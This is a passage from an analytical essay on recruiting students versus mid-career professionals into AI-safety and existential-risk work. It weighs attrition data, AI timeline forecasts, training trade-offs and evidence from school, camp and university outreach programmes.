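The review goes too far when it calls top early performance "not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that want future world-class performers. It recommends looking for young people who are above average but not at the top and who have practised several disciplines, which describes a very large group. Even if practising several disciplines trebled the chances of an athlete who had missed the international junior level, they would rise only from 0.44% to about 1.3%, still far below 18%. Such breadth may be more useful for choosing among students who already stand out, although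 the review did not test that.

### Two ways of choosing wrongly

A recruiter who selects early will choose some people who do not go on to excel and miss others who develop late. A scout who takes all 1,000 international juniors in the table above will choose 820 who do not go on to excel and miss 440 who develop late. Among mathematics Olympiad gold medallists, 55 in 56 had won no major science prize, though many of them may be excellent researchers. In the same study, 95% of the prizes went to people who had never competed in any of the five Olympiads. The 95% figure exaggerates the problem a little, because the Olympiads were much smaller when many of today's prize-winners were at school.

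The psychologist Lewis Terman's study of gifted children is the usual example of a test missing very able people. In the 1920s he selected about 1,500 children in California and followed them through life. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whose scores had been too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. This is weaker evidence against Terman's test than people suppose, because even a very good test would probably have picked no future laureates. If one child in a million wins a Nobel Prize and high scorers are a hundred times as likely to win one, 1,500 high scorers would produce 0.15 laureates on average.

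While supervisors are scarce, choosing the wrong people does more harm to a small field than missing good ones. Suppose an organisation has enough senior staff to train ten people. It needs ten who will do well, and has no room this year for the hundreds of other able people it overlooked. But each poor choice uses a tenth of its training capacity, and may take up two or three years that the recruit could have spent learning something else.

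Evidence from sport and mathematics indicates that recruiters can identify a group of young people with far better odds of success than average, but not which of them will succeed. Someone who believes that a few people achieve most of the results might still argue for selecting early, because one missed genius could outweigh hundreds of wasted places. That argument depends on recruiters being able to recognise the genius.

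Missing late developers does little harm only if they can still join the field later. By 35 they have done work that an employer can judge directly, instead of guessing from a school competition. If the field fills its posts with people chosen at age 20, or expects senior applicants to have belonged to the movement since university, it loses late developers for good. A small field would do better to start its young recruits on short placements, which limit the harm from a wrong choice, and to keep some posts for people in their thirties and forties who have proved themselves elsewhere.

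## How much a longer career is worth

Keeping some posts for people in their thirties and forties leaves fewer for students. A 22-year-old has many more working years ahead than a 35-year-old, which recruiters can cite as a reason to favour students. Those extra years count for less because some recruits leave, young ones usually need training before they are useful, and the work may stop mattering long before they retire.

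One formula covers all of this:

value per unit of cost = (1/*C*) × Σ *y*(*t*) × *s*(*t*), summed over the years *t* = 0, 1, …, *T* − 1

- *y*(*t*) is the recruit's output in year *t* after recruitment, which is zero during training.
- *s*(*t*) is the chance that the recruit is still in the field that year. If a constant share *a* of recruits leaves each year, it equals (1 − *a*)^*t*.
- *T* is the number of years until the recruit retires or the work stops mattering, whichever comes first.
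- *C* is the cost of recruiting one such person.

The recruiter multiplies each year's output by the chance that the person is still doing the work, adds up the results, and divides the total by the cost. The recruiter must still adjust the result for what would have happened anyway.

### Two recruits compared

The assumptions in this example are invented. One recruit is 22 and needs two years of training. The other is 35 and starts at once. Both retire at 65. Each produces one unit a year while working, except in the last column, where the older recruit produces 1.5.

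| Yearly attrition | Years that count | Recruit of 22 | Recruit of 35 | Recruit of 35, 1.5 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All until retirement | 15.8 | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| 2% | All until retirement | 27.0 | 22.7 | 34.1 |
| 5% | Next ten only | 6.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2% | Next ten only | 7.2 | 9.1 | 13.7 |

The younger recruit has 41 working years after training and the older one has 30. If 5% of people leave the field each year, those 11 extra years add almost no expected work. The younger recruit has a 21% chance of still being in the field at 52, when the older one retires, so her last 13 years add about two years of expected work, which is about as much as she lost while training.

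If both recruits are equally productive, the younger recruit stays behind until the older one retires. She catches up 34 years after recruitment at 2% attrition and 42 years after at 5%. For someone recruited in 2026, the benefit of a longer career therefore comes entirely from work done after 2056.

The last column puts the younger recruit at a disadvantage because it doesn't raise her output when she reaches 35. If her output rises to 1.5 at that age, her full-career total is 19.9 at 5% attrition, still below the older recruit's 23.6. At 2% it is 35.8, slightly above his 34.1. The ten-year figures don't change, because she would be only 31 at the end of the period.

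The resources needed to recruit each person can outweigh all of these differences. In the case least favourable to the student, the older recruit gives about twice as much work, so the student is the better choice if recruiting her takes less than half the resources. Recruiters who think students are much easier to persuade may find that condition easy to meet. But *C* should include the scarce time spent training the recruit as well as the conversations that persuaded her.

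### Shlegeris's discount

Shlegeris made a similar calculation about school pupils. He compared someone starting secondary school with someone four years older who is starting university. Their careers are the same length, but the pupil's begins four years later. If work loses 10% of its value for each year it is delayed, the pupil's career is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the student's.

He thought it plausible that pupils were 35% cheaper to recruit. Dividing 0.66 by 0.65 gives about 1, so on his figures the two are about equally good value.

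His discount reflects the belief that work done now is worth more than work done later. It doesn't account for pupils who lose interest before they can do any work. With 5% attrition over the four extra years, the pupil's value falls to about 53% of the student's. Todd was referring to this loss when he said that pupils could drift away during their studies.

### How many people leave

The example gives different answers at 2% and 5% attrition, so recruiters need to know which is closer to the actual rate. The available figures measure how many people leave effective altruism, which is only a rough guide to how many leave existential risk work, because a member who moves from pandemic work to animal welfare still counts as having stayed.

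Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) gives an early estimate of how many people keep up their commitment. It covers 38 people he met in his first year in the movement, all of whom had identified with it for at least six months and had taken some action, such as running a group. Sixteen had been giving about half their income or making a comparable commitment, and five years later nine still were. Of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth or the equivalent, eight still were. By these counts, 44% of the first group and 64% of the second had cut back, although Savoie's text gives about 30% and 60%.

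Savoie counted only people he had kept in touch with, and he thought he tended to lose touch with those who left. That would make his figures too low. But the figures also include people who cut back without leaving. He later said that about three-quarters of those who fell from the first group had moved to the second, which suggests that only about two of the 16 had left altogether.

Benjamin Todd's *More empirical data on value drift* (2020) compared this estimate with five others. Todd counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and doing work it considers valuable.

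| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's more committed contacts | 16 | 5 years | 44% cut back or left |
| Savoie's less committed contacts | 22 | 5 years | 64% cut back or left |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's staff and volunteers in 2011 | 17 | 9 years | 18% left, 12% cut back |
| Everyone at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | 14% left |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% left |
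| Respondents to the movement's 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% missing |
| People who made the career changes 80,000 Hours rated highest | About 27 | About 2 years | None left |
| Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income | Not stated | 5 years | 23% left, from a rough estimate of 5% a year |

The lowest figures come from people close to the movement's centre, whose friends and colleagues judged whether they had left. Of the 24 speakers, 20 were working for the movement's organisations in 2020. Those organisations had been growing, so the speakers may have stayed partly because jobs were available, which a student joining a crowded field can't count on.

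The survey figure has the opposite fault. It compares the number of people who answered in 2014 with the 885 respondents in 2018 who said they had joined by 2014, so anyone who stayed in the movement but ignored the later survey is counted as having left. Hurford points out this problem in *EA Survey 2018* and adds that no comparable figures from other movements show what a normal rate of departure would be.

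Todd estimates that over five years, 10% of the most committed and socially connected people cut back or leave, compared with 20% of people about as engaged as a typical employee of the movement's organisations, 30% of keen followers without strong social ties, and 40% of Giving What We Can members who do little else. These are equivalent to about 2%, 4%, 7% and 10% a year. The two rates in the example therefore suit people near the centre of the movement. At 10% a year, the recruit of 22 gives 8.0 years of work over a full career and the recruit of 35 gives 9.6.

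None of these samples shows whether people who join young leave sooner. Savoie found that people had often cut back after life changes such as starting work, moving city, marrying or having children, most of which students have yet to go through. If the recruit of 22 has a 5% chance of leaving each year and the recruit of 35 has a 2% chance, the comparison becomes 15.8 years for the younger recruit against 22.7 for the older. Todd expected no big rise in departures when members had children, but he was unsure because most were still under 35.

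The movement itself may cause some apparent departures. A commenter on Savoie's post wrote that after she had a baby, people she had known for years assumed she no longer cared about her impact, though nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. She added that members often share opportunities informally, so people who seem uninterested stop hearing about them.

People probably become less likely to leave the movement the longer they have stayed. This strengthens the case for recruiting young people, because a younger recruit's extra years come at the end of her career. For the most committed members, Todd supposes that 10% leave in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty. On these assumptions, about 70% stay for the rest of their careers, and someone with 40 working years ahead can expect to give about 30 of them. However, the movement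 is too young for anyone to have seen how many members leave in their third decade of involvement.

Todd also assumed in his estimates that the movement would continue in roughly the same form, and he noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, had been one of the movement's largest donors.

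Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* finds that people abandon its lifelong pledge faster than the organisation had previously estimated, while those who stay give more over time. People who first take a temporary pledge keep the lifelong one at much higher rates than the average pledger. The temporary pledge may have strengthened their commitment, or it may have deterred people who would have left from taking the lifelong one. Pledging money is a smaller commitment than choosing a career, so these results are only a rough guide to who will stay in a job.

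### When recruiting beats doing the work

The example treats each year's work as equally valuable until a cut-off. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that the value of a year's work also depends on the kind of work and on how far away the danger is.

Ord began with a reason for delay, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then find that the danger came from another kind, or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

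Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early:

- **Course setting** means working out whether the field is heading in the right direction, since a large effort is harder to turn round later.
- **Self-improvement** covers training and anything else that gives a person or an organisation a lasting gain, because an early gain is useful for longer.
- **Growth** means increasing the money or labour available later, and recruiting is his main example.

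Research that must pass through many stages in sequence also has to begin early, though Ord was less sure how early.

Recruits can recruit others, so growth compounds. Ord suggested that an hour spent building the movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. If the movement grows by 20% a year, an invented rate within the range he had in mind, one hour becomes about 95 after 25 years but only about two after four. His argument is therefore much weaker when little time remains. By then people can also foresee the risks better, because they can see the systems they are worried about.

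Growing the movement is not always the best choice, even when there is plenty of time. Growth levels off once the most receptive people have joined, and expanding too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Ord also granted that some early research is necessary, because it shows whether a danger is credible and earns the respect of other academics. One commenter added that a movement attracts people who want to do research by doing interesting research, since talking about research attracts people who like to talk about it.

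When Ord wrote, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. He concluded that the field should put more of its effort over the next decade into growth, course setting and self-improvement, and more into research on specific risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so by his argument research should now get a larger share, even if the forecasts had not changed.

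Ord argues for recruiting early in the life of the field, which need not mean recruiting young people. A 50-year-old professor who brings in five colleagues contributes to the field's growth, just as a student who brings in five friends does, and the colleagues can start work sooner.

### How soon AI might cut careers short

AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI systems will match or exceed people at most work, have become much shorter since Ord wrote. In a May interview for 80,000 Hours (Qureshi, 2026), Todd said that many of the people he considered the best AI forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd argued that if AI systems could do that research themselves, several years of progress might happen in one.

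In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Clark also argued from Anthropic's revenue, which he said had grown about tenfold a year for three years. Extending that trend, he said, would imply AGI in three or four years. But no company can keep growing that fast for long, because its revenue would soon exceed the whole economy. The trend is as likely to break as to lead to AGI. Clark also works at a company building these systems, so he has better information than most people and a stake in the answer.

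Todd plans for slower outcomes as well. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from the same month, he describes three scenarios:

- AI companies automate their research within one to four years, and very capable general systems follow soon afterwards, perhaps in 2028.
- Automation comes in the early 2030s, and further progress depends on building many more chips. Very powerful systems then arrive by the end of that decade.
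- Present methods run out of steam, computing power becomes too expensive to keep expanding, and progress stalls until someone finds a new approach or the economy grows enough to pay for more.

He thinks the third is increasingly unlikely but does not rule it out. He expects computing power to keep growing at its current pace until about 2028 and more slowly until about 2032, after which the last obstacles might be very hard to overcome. He also notes that forecasters known for expecting AGI very soon, including Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2050, which leaves about a 10% chance that it comes later.

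A recruiter should not simply set *T* to the date of AGI. Todd argues that people should consider when they can do the most good, and that the years just after AGI may offer as many chances as the years before it. He advises planning over five to ten years, even for people who expect AGI sooner. For comparison, he cites the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who considered how AI affects the decision to marry and expected a marriage to have ten years before the world became too strange to plan for.

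With a horizon of five or ten years, the older recruit in the example contributes more. He would also contribute more in Todd's second scenario, even if useful work continued for a decade after powerful systems arrived, because that work would still end within 30 years. The student's longer career is an advantage only if progress stalls.

### Recruiting for a world where progress slows

Some members of the movement reply that they should recruit students precisely because progress might stall. They argue that a student recruited today could not do much if AI arrives in two years, but that if governments or companies slow AI down, the field will have decades of work to do and will need many people who have cared about the subject since their twenties.

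Suppose that either only the next ten years count or a whole career does, and that both recruits produce equally and cost the same. At 2% annual attrition, the student is the better choice unless the chance that only ten years count exceeds about 69%. At 5%, the older recruit is better once that chance exceeds about 7%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a recruiter should therefore choose the student at 2% attrition (17.1 expected years of work against 15.9) and the older recruit at 5% (11.9 against 11.0). On these figures, whether recruits stay matters just as much as AI timelines.

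The even weighting is right only if a year's work matters equally in both worlds, which is unlikely. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that if AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each will have done a larger share of the total. Another replied that whoever starts first takes the easiest problems and leaves harder ones to others, so the advantage cancels out. That reply holds only if others will have time to take up the work, and they may not if AI arrives in three years.

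Recruiters can also postpone approaching students more easily than professionals. If progress has stalled by 2030, there will be a new group of 22-year-olds with whole careers ahead of them. But if the field needs a particular civil servant in 2028, recruiters have to approach that person soon. This favours recruiting professionals for now, although stopping student recruitment altogether would be harmful. Student groups lose their organisers every few years as members graduate, and are hard to restart once they have closed. If progress does stall, the students who join in 2026 could also be running teams by 2036.

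People at different career stages can be equally uncertain about how quickly AI will advance and still plan for different outcomes. Qureshi notes that a new graduate has far less influence today than a senior government official. The official could act at once if AI advanced quickly, so she has good reason to prepare for that. The graduate can do little in the next year and might reasonably bet on having more time.

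### Whether to keep studying

Recruits face the same trade-off when they decide how long to train. Suppose a year of training raises someone's output by a share *g* in every later year, and *T* years count in total. If the person produces nothing while training, the year pays off when

(*T* − 1) × (1 + *g*) > *T*, which is the same as *T* > (1 + *g*)/*g*

Training that raises someone's output by 20% is worthwhile only if more than six years of their career count. The threshold is about four and a third years for a 30% gain and two years for a doubling.

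Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost time in roughly four or five years, and so made sense even for someone with a five-year horizon. The formula gives a slightly different answer, since four years at 1.2 produce 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without training. His advice still holds if later years matter enough. For example, if the fifth year is worth three times as much as each of the others, the total is 7.2 with training and 7 without. Todd also says that people can often gain far more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

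An earlier guide, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, recommends that people under 24 usually focus on building career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials that help them achieve more later). It recommends that people over 30 usually focus on using the skills they have, and says those in between could do either. If AI cuts off everyone's career at the same time, young people don't have more time to use their training. The advice must then depend on young people having more to learn, so that a year of study improves their work more.

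The guide suggests that people with some experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. Beginners may find a junior job or a fellowship right away, but most will need one to three years to build a skill first. The guide says finishing university can be a worthwhile detour, so it gives little support to the students who left Harvard and MIT without a job lined up. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) suggests that people working on other causes should also consider plans that produce results sooner.

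A doctorate is the hardest training to justify because it can take six years. If only the next ten years count and the student produces nothing useful until she finishes, she has four years left and must become two and a half times as productive to break even. Someone who expects the outcome to be decided within four years could not justify starting one. But many doctoral students do research that the field can use while they study, so they give up much less useful work.

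*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that personal fit should count for more than the median timeline forecast, because the forecasts are very uncertain and people differ greatly in how well a particular doctorate suits them. That is good advice for a student choosing between a doctorate on AI safety and a job she would do badly. It is less convincing if the doctorate is on an unrelated subject and she plans to join the field afterwards, because the value of that plan depends almost entirely on how much time is left.

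## Programmes for school pupils and university students

Most recruits learn about the field long before they have to decide whether to do a doctorate. Some attend a workshop that a visitor gives to their whole class at school. A few win places at a camp for exceptional pupils, where they live and study together for up to two weeks. Others join a university group and meet every week to discuss set readings, sometimes for several years.

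These differences affect how far the results can be trusted. A class workshop reaches pupils who did not choose it, so if they become interested soon afterwards, the workshop probably contributed. Camps pick pupils who would have done well anyway, and groups keep only the students who like them. None of the programmes described here seems to have published a comparison with similar young people who did not take part.

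### Workshops for whole classes

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) made the most thorough attempt to bring effective altruism into ordinary schools. It taught pupils, mostly aged 16 to 18, to compare charities by how much good they do per dollar. Its full course covered existential risk alongside ethics, global poverty, animal welfare and careers, so its results are only indirect evidence about recruiting for existential risk work.

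SHIC relied on volunteers when it began in 2016. Eleven university students in six countries agreed to help pupils set up groups, but only one of them used the materials with pupils, and this did not lead to a group. SHIC also looked for pupils who would lead clubs themselves. Catherine Low, a former teacher who managed SHIC from 2018, reports that 98 possible leaders had a first call with a mentor. Surveys recorded 82 pupils starting the course and 21 finishing it. The true numbers may have been about four times higher, because many leaders did not pass the surveys on.

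In January 2018 SHIC switched to paid instructors, who mostly visited schools around Vancouver. Pupils compared three or four charities and chose which would receive a real donation. The instructor then introduced the movement's main ideas. Just over half the pupils had a single session of about 80 minutes. The others usually had three sessions, which added an exercise in choosing between causes and a discussion of careers. Bullock and Low's *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* reports 106 workshops that year, with 2,580 participants at 40 institutions.

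SHIC wanted to know whether schools would invite it, whether pupils' opinions changed, and whether any pupils returned for further sessions. Schools were more interested than SHIC had expected, and a quarter of those it contacted booked at least one workshop.

The evidence on opinions is weaker. *Students for High-Impact Charity* (Bullock, Low and colleagues, 2018) compared 168 pupils' answers before and after a workshop. Most answers moved slightly in the direction SHIC wanted. But pupils were no more likely to say they planned a career that would do as much good as possible, the answer a recruiter would care about most. Many had already said so before the workshop, which left little room for an increase.

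The largest change was in pupils' choice of charity. Before the workshop, one of the 325 pupils who named a charity chose one that SHIC considered effective. Afterwards, 84 of 131 did. The instructor had just told them about these charities, so the change mainly shows that they remembered what they had heard. When SHIC emailed 662 pupils three months later, only 58 started the survey. Four of them described something they had done as a result of the workshop, such as raising money or giving up meat.

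SHIC cared most about whether pupils came back. In late 2018 it invited several hundred to an advanced workshop in central Vancouver (it first reported 508 invitations, and later 392). Seventeen expressed interest and five came. Two returned for a second workshop in December. In March 2019 SHIC announced that it was suspending its outreach, partly because it had less to offer donors who wanted pupils to stay involved and partly because its parent organisation had better uses for the staff.

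Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours added up the results of SHIC and several similar projects, which together had taken more than five years of full-time work. He counted three pupils who had become interested enough to join a university group or change their career plans, and 10 to 20 who had eaten less meat or raised money for recommended charities. He thought these results were poor compared with those of running a university group.

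Mayer credited Low's work with most of this small success. Before SHIC hired instructors, Low had taught 16-hour courses to 41 senior pupils at her own school in New Zealand. Two of them stayed visibly interested after leaving, and one of these chose to study microbiology instead of medicine, hoping to work on global threats to public health. Low thinks that neither would have found the movement otherwise. At first she thought the courses suggested that visiting instructors could do the same in other schools. After the workshops, she concluded that the courses had probably worked because she already knew the pupils and remained available to them.

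Baxter Bullock, who co-founded SHIC, still thinks the workshops may have worked, because a pupil who hears about effective charities at 16 might remember them years later when choosing a degree or deciding what to do with an inheritance. He is right that a survey after three months could not detect this, but a later survey would not have been enough either, because some pupils would have become interested without a workshop. SHIC could have randomly chosen half of the schools that wanted a workshop to wait two years, as a comparison group.

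### Too young, or too little time?

Shlegeris blamed the short, unselective format of these projects, and Low and Mayer had already conceded much of this in 2019. Low suggested a longer programme for highly promising pupils might succeed, especially if it carried a famous university's name. Mayer said good results from a selective camp would raise his opinion of targeted outreach, but not of talks to whole classes.

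Still, the format can't be the only explanation. Pupils volunteered to lead the clubs, and their course took at least six hours, yet few seem to have completed it. Low found that pupils in their last year at school were the most engaged, while younger ones treated her course as an intellectual exercise.

An Australian project called Run to Better Days also found older listeners more promising. Each year 15 to 20 volunteers, mostly medical students, run a relay of about 1,000 kilometres and stop to give talks on world poverty. They have spoken to 35,000 people, about 70% of them school pupils. The organisers know of two listeners whom the talks greatly affected, both university students, but they made little effort to follow up the pupils and may have missed some. One of the two, Peter McIntyre, was already giving away about 30% of his income. He thinks he would probably not have made a major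 career change without the friends he made through the run, and he later founded a programme for pupils.

Hurford worried that good pupils say what authority figures want to hear, and SHIC's results are consistent with this. Teachers reported lively classes, and 18% of pupils said in a survey straight after the workshop that they were interested in an advanced one, but hardly any came. Their interest may still have been sincere, since some faced a long journey and few people of that age read email. Sebastian Becker, who taught parts of the course to 29 children aged 10 and 11 in England, was surprised by how readily they accepted its arguments. Most wanted to donate to a different charity after his lessons than before.

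Todd's objections are harder to test. Nobody followed pupils through university to see how many lost interest. He also doubted that the movement had much new advice for them. When a commenter listed some, he accepted only one item as unfamiliar, the argument that one more doctor makes little difference. Low's most successful pupil was the one who gave up medicine. That is only one case, but it suggests that the advice matters most to pupils about to commit to a long professional degree.

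### Camps and fellowships for exceptional pupils

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week American camp, is the oldest of the selective programmes. It takes pupils with exceptional mathematical ability, many of whom have done well in national or international competitions. In a 2015 funding proposal, its organisers planned classes on AI, on avoiding errors in reasoning and on choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety as a leading option.

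Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) puts the SPARC camp's 2015 budget at about $90,000. The budget was low partly because almost all the instructors were volunteers. Open Philanthropy gave $304,000 over two years. It said it could not easily judge the results, because the camp was three years old and its students were still at school, so it relied on its high opinion of the instructors. Open Philanthropy (2022) later added $700,000 over two years, and Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* (2024) records an "exit grant" of $180,000. These grant announcements give no figures for what former students went on to do.

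The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) follows a similar plan, with about 40 mathematically gifted students a year, aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy first gave it $340,000 over two years, or about $4,250 per student if the grant covered the whole cost. The camp then belonged to the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. It later became independent and received another $510,000 from Open Philanthropy.

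People who know these camps disagree widely about their results. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, one commenter who had reviewed similar programmes was excited about the careers of one participant in three, but admitted having had a reason to be optimistic and could not say how many would have chosen those careers anyway. Another could think of nobody in Britain or the rest of Europe from such a programme who was working full-time for the movement, and guessed that fewer than 1% do. A third replied that the European camp had started only in 2016, so most of its participants were still studying. All three were relying on memory, which explains how the estimates could differ more than thirtyfold.

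Even a complete list of alumni would not show whether the camp made a difference. Young people who do well in the Mathematical Olympiad have excellent prospects, so a camp that taught them nothing would still have impressive alumni. To find out, the organisers could choose more finalists than they have room for and draw lots among them. Gaule and his colleagues did something similar with their online course in combinatorics, which shows that a lottery is practical even with the strongest young mathematicians.

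The Atlas Fellowship was far more expensive. When it launched in 2022, it offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer programme. By July of that year it had received $5 million from Open Philanthropy and $5 million from the FTX Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. One hundred scholarships would cost $5 million, half of that funding.

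Applicants to the Atlas Fellowship answered written questions, solved puzzles and were interviewed. The 111 fellows chosen in 2022 came from 18 countries and spent 11 days near the University of California, Berkeley, discussing subjects such as AI and how to weigh evidence. In its second year the fellowship cut the scholarship to $10,000.

A student Atlas had rejected asked why it needed such large scholarships when SPARC and ESPR attracted talented pupils without them. Some fellows answered that the money let them take a gap year or avoid debt. One reported a poll, answered by 50 to 60 fellows, in which 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their borrowing and only seven said their parents were already paying for everything. Fellows had an obvious reason to say more money would help, but their answers are consistent with Field's finding that debt influences students'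 choices. The answers don't show that Atlas needed to offer $50,000 to attract the same applicants.

The Atlas Fellowship closed after two summers. Its *November 2023 Update* (2023) explains that donors were unlikely to pay for hundreds of fellows a year, the scale its founders had hoped for. One of the programme's two main funders had disappeared when FTX collapsed. The update adds that the programme had helped its fellows less than one founder had expected, and that some staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

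Non-Trivial, which McIntyre founded, costs much less per person because it runs online. *Non-Trivial Fellowship* (McIntyre) describes an eight-week course in which people aged 14 to 20 start a research, policy or business project. Each participant received a $500 scholarship, and the best projects shared up to $30,000 in prizes. For summer 2024, Non-Trivial (2024) planned to accept 200 people and tested applicants on probability, brainteasers and game theory. The 200 scholarships would total $100,000, as much as Atlas had first offered to two fellows.

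In December 2024 Non-Trivial said that it had received more than 35,000 applications in two years, and that former participants had co-written reports for the United Nations and published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those reports and papers are the work of its most successful participants, and Non-Trivial does not say how many others did nothing further. At the time, it was about $360,000 short of the funding it needed for 2025.

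Leaf, a British programme, also moved towards selecting its pupils. Jamie Harris had taught the SHIC course as a voluntary club at a college near London. About 20 pupils came to the first sessions and ten to the last, and none accepted his offer to discuss their career plans. He later appealed for staff and mentors for Leaf, which he described as "programmes for exceptional teenagers", in a post listed in the EA Forum's *Effective altruism outreach in schools*. Leaf and Non-Trivial now run separate programmes under one charity, and they offer to share data on applications and outcomes with anyone who asks.

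Early in 2026 Non-Trivial accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants to a research course, and the almost 3,300 it rejected could serve as a comparison group. If it selected applicants by score, it could estimate the course's effect by comparing those just above and just below the cut-off, as Dobbie and Fryer did for Teach For America. It would have to follow both groups into their twenties, because 16-year-olds have not yet chosen their careers.

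Programmes with more ordinary aims can measure their results sooner, because almost all their pupils soon take exams, whereas very few pupils will ever apply for a job in biosecurity. The Nuffield Foundation's *STEM research placements had positive long-term impacts on young people’s opportunities* reports that British pupils who took part in its research placements scored nearly one grade higher on average in science and mathematics A-levels.

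### Student groups at universities

Effective altruism groups usually begin by inviting students to an introductory course with weekly readings and discussion. Those who stay interested can take a more advanced course, talk through their career plans with an organiser or help to run the group. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) describes a group at Brown University that offered all of this after the Centre gave its organiser a grant. Within a year the group went from no highly engaged members to 37, by the organiser's count.

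The Centre for Effective Altruism also surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its larger grants in 2019. It judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. It then estimated how much difference the group had made to each of the 86, rating 64 cases as weak, 19 as moderate and three as strong. These ratings are informed guesses, because the charity was assessing groups it had funded and had no comparison with students outside them. But it had a reason to overstate their effect, which makes it more believable that the effect on most members was small.

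Groups received more credit in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people doing or interested in longtermist work. Respondents said what had increased the good they could expect to do, and Rose reports that organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit, books and other writing 20% to 30%, and groups and online forums 10% to 20%. But when respondents listed the few things that had mattered most, they mentioned groups far more often than any of the other 33 influences in the survey. A group may be the reason a student first meets someone from 80,000 Hours or reads a particular book, so any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary.

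University groups received about two-thirds to three-quarters of the credit for groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40% to 55%. If groups and forums account for at most a fifth of the total, these four universities' groups account for at most about a ninth. That is a large share for a few student societies, but it does not show that a new group elsewhere would do as well. Rose points out that some other leading universities had no group until 2016 or later. The people who recommended respondents may also have known more graduates of these four universities than of others.

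The survey also leaves out most of the students who attended. It included 155 people who had some contact with a local group, while groups that answered a separate survey had dealt with almost 12,000 people in 2020 alone. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a success rate, because many of those people were newcomers or casual visitors and the two surveys cover different years. But a group could have helped a few people start excellent careers and still have had no effect on nearly everyone who came.

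Moss found similar results among a wider range of members. In the movement's own 2020 survey, 25.6% named a group among the largest influences on their ability to do good. More named personal contacts (38.7%) and the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%). Many people presumably made those contacts through a group, and the survey can't separate the influence of groups from that of personal contacts.

Running a group may do more for a student than attending one. Rose notes that a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the group they credited, and some said this had mattered to them. School outreach also did more for the people running it. Seven people involved in Run to Better Days pledged a tenth of their income, while the organisers knew of two listeners they had strongly affected. McCurdy, who arranged 50-minute classes for pupils at Yale, doubted that the pupils retained much but thought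 the students who taught them had learned a good deal.

People who volunteer to organise something are already keen, so their enthusiasm may not come from the work. But results from Teach For America suggest that giving keen people a job to do can still change them. A group that gives 15 students real responsibility may therefore achieve more than one that persuades 150 to attend a talk.

The existential risk initiatives at Stanford, in Cambridge and in Switzerland have paid students to spend a summer on a research project with a mentor. The University of Chicago's fellowship works in much the same way. A student who spends ten weeks studying pandemic preparedness learns more about whether she likes the work than she would in a reading group, and her mentor learns more about how well she does it.

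Many new groups focus on AI safety. Kairos, which took over funding their organisers from Open Philanthropy, supports them with money and advice through its Pathfinder Fellowship. These groups can teach technical skills that a student could also use outside the field, which makes joining one less risky, but they depend much more on a single job market.

### Persuasion and inquiry

Some members of the movement complain that group organisers try harder to persuade students than to help them think. Organisers have an incentive to do this when funders judge a group by how many highly engaged members it has. A student who reads all the material, finds the case for AI risk unconvincing and leaves would count as a failure, even if she had thought about it more carefully than those who stayed.

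McCurdy's classes at Yale show how reasonable people come to work this way. She knew that 50 minutes would not change anyone's behaviour, so she aimed mainly to "prime" pupils with the movement's name and ideas, hoping they would react well the next time they came across them. She had noticed that new students often had false ideas about the movement, such as that it was only for vegans. Correcting those ideas is fair, but teaching pupils to feel positive about a movement does not make them better at judging its claims.

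Other teachers gave pupils more to work with. One, at a science college in Britain, had his club make numerical estimates of the effects of different careers, so the pupils had to state their assumptions. The Harvard event with Soares is another good model, because Kestin's objections took almost three times as long as the opening talk.

Since Open Philanthropy's survey, the main changes have been in what groups discuss and who pays for them. Neither change removes the incentive to persuade. An AI safety group can at least set exercises that have right and wrong answers, but its members still have to judge for themselves how likely a catastrophe is. The Centre for Effective Altruism sensibly asked in its review whether members understood the ideas they acted on. Funders could go further and ask organisers for the best objection their members had raised, and whether the course had changed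 because of it.

### What recruiters owe young people

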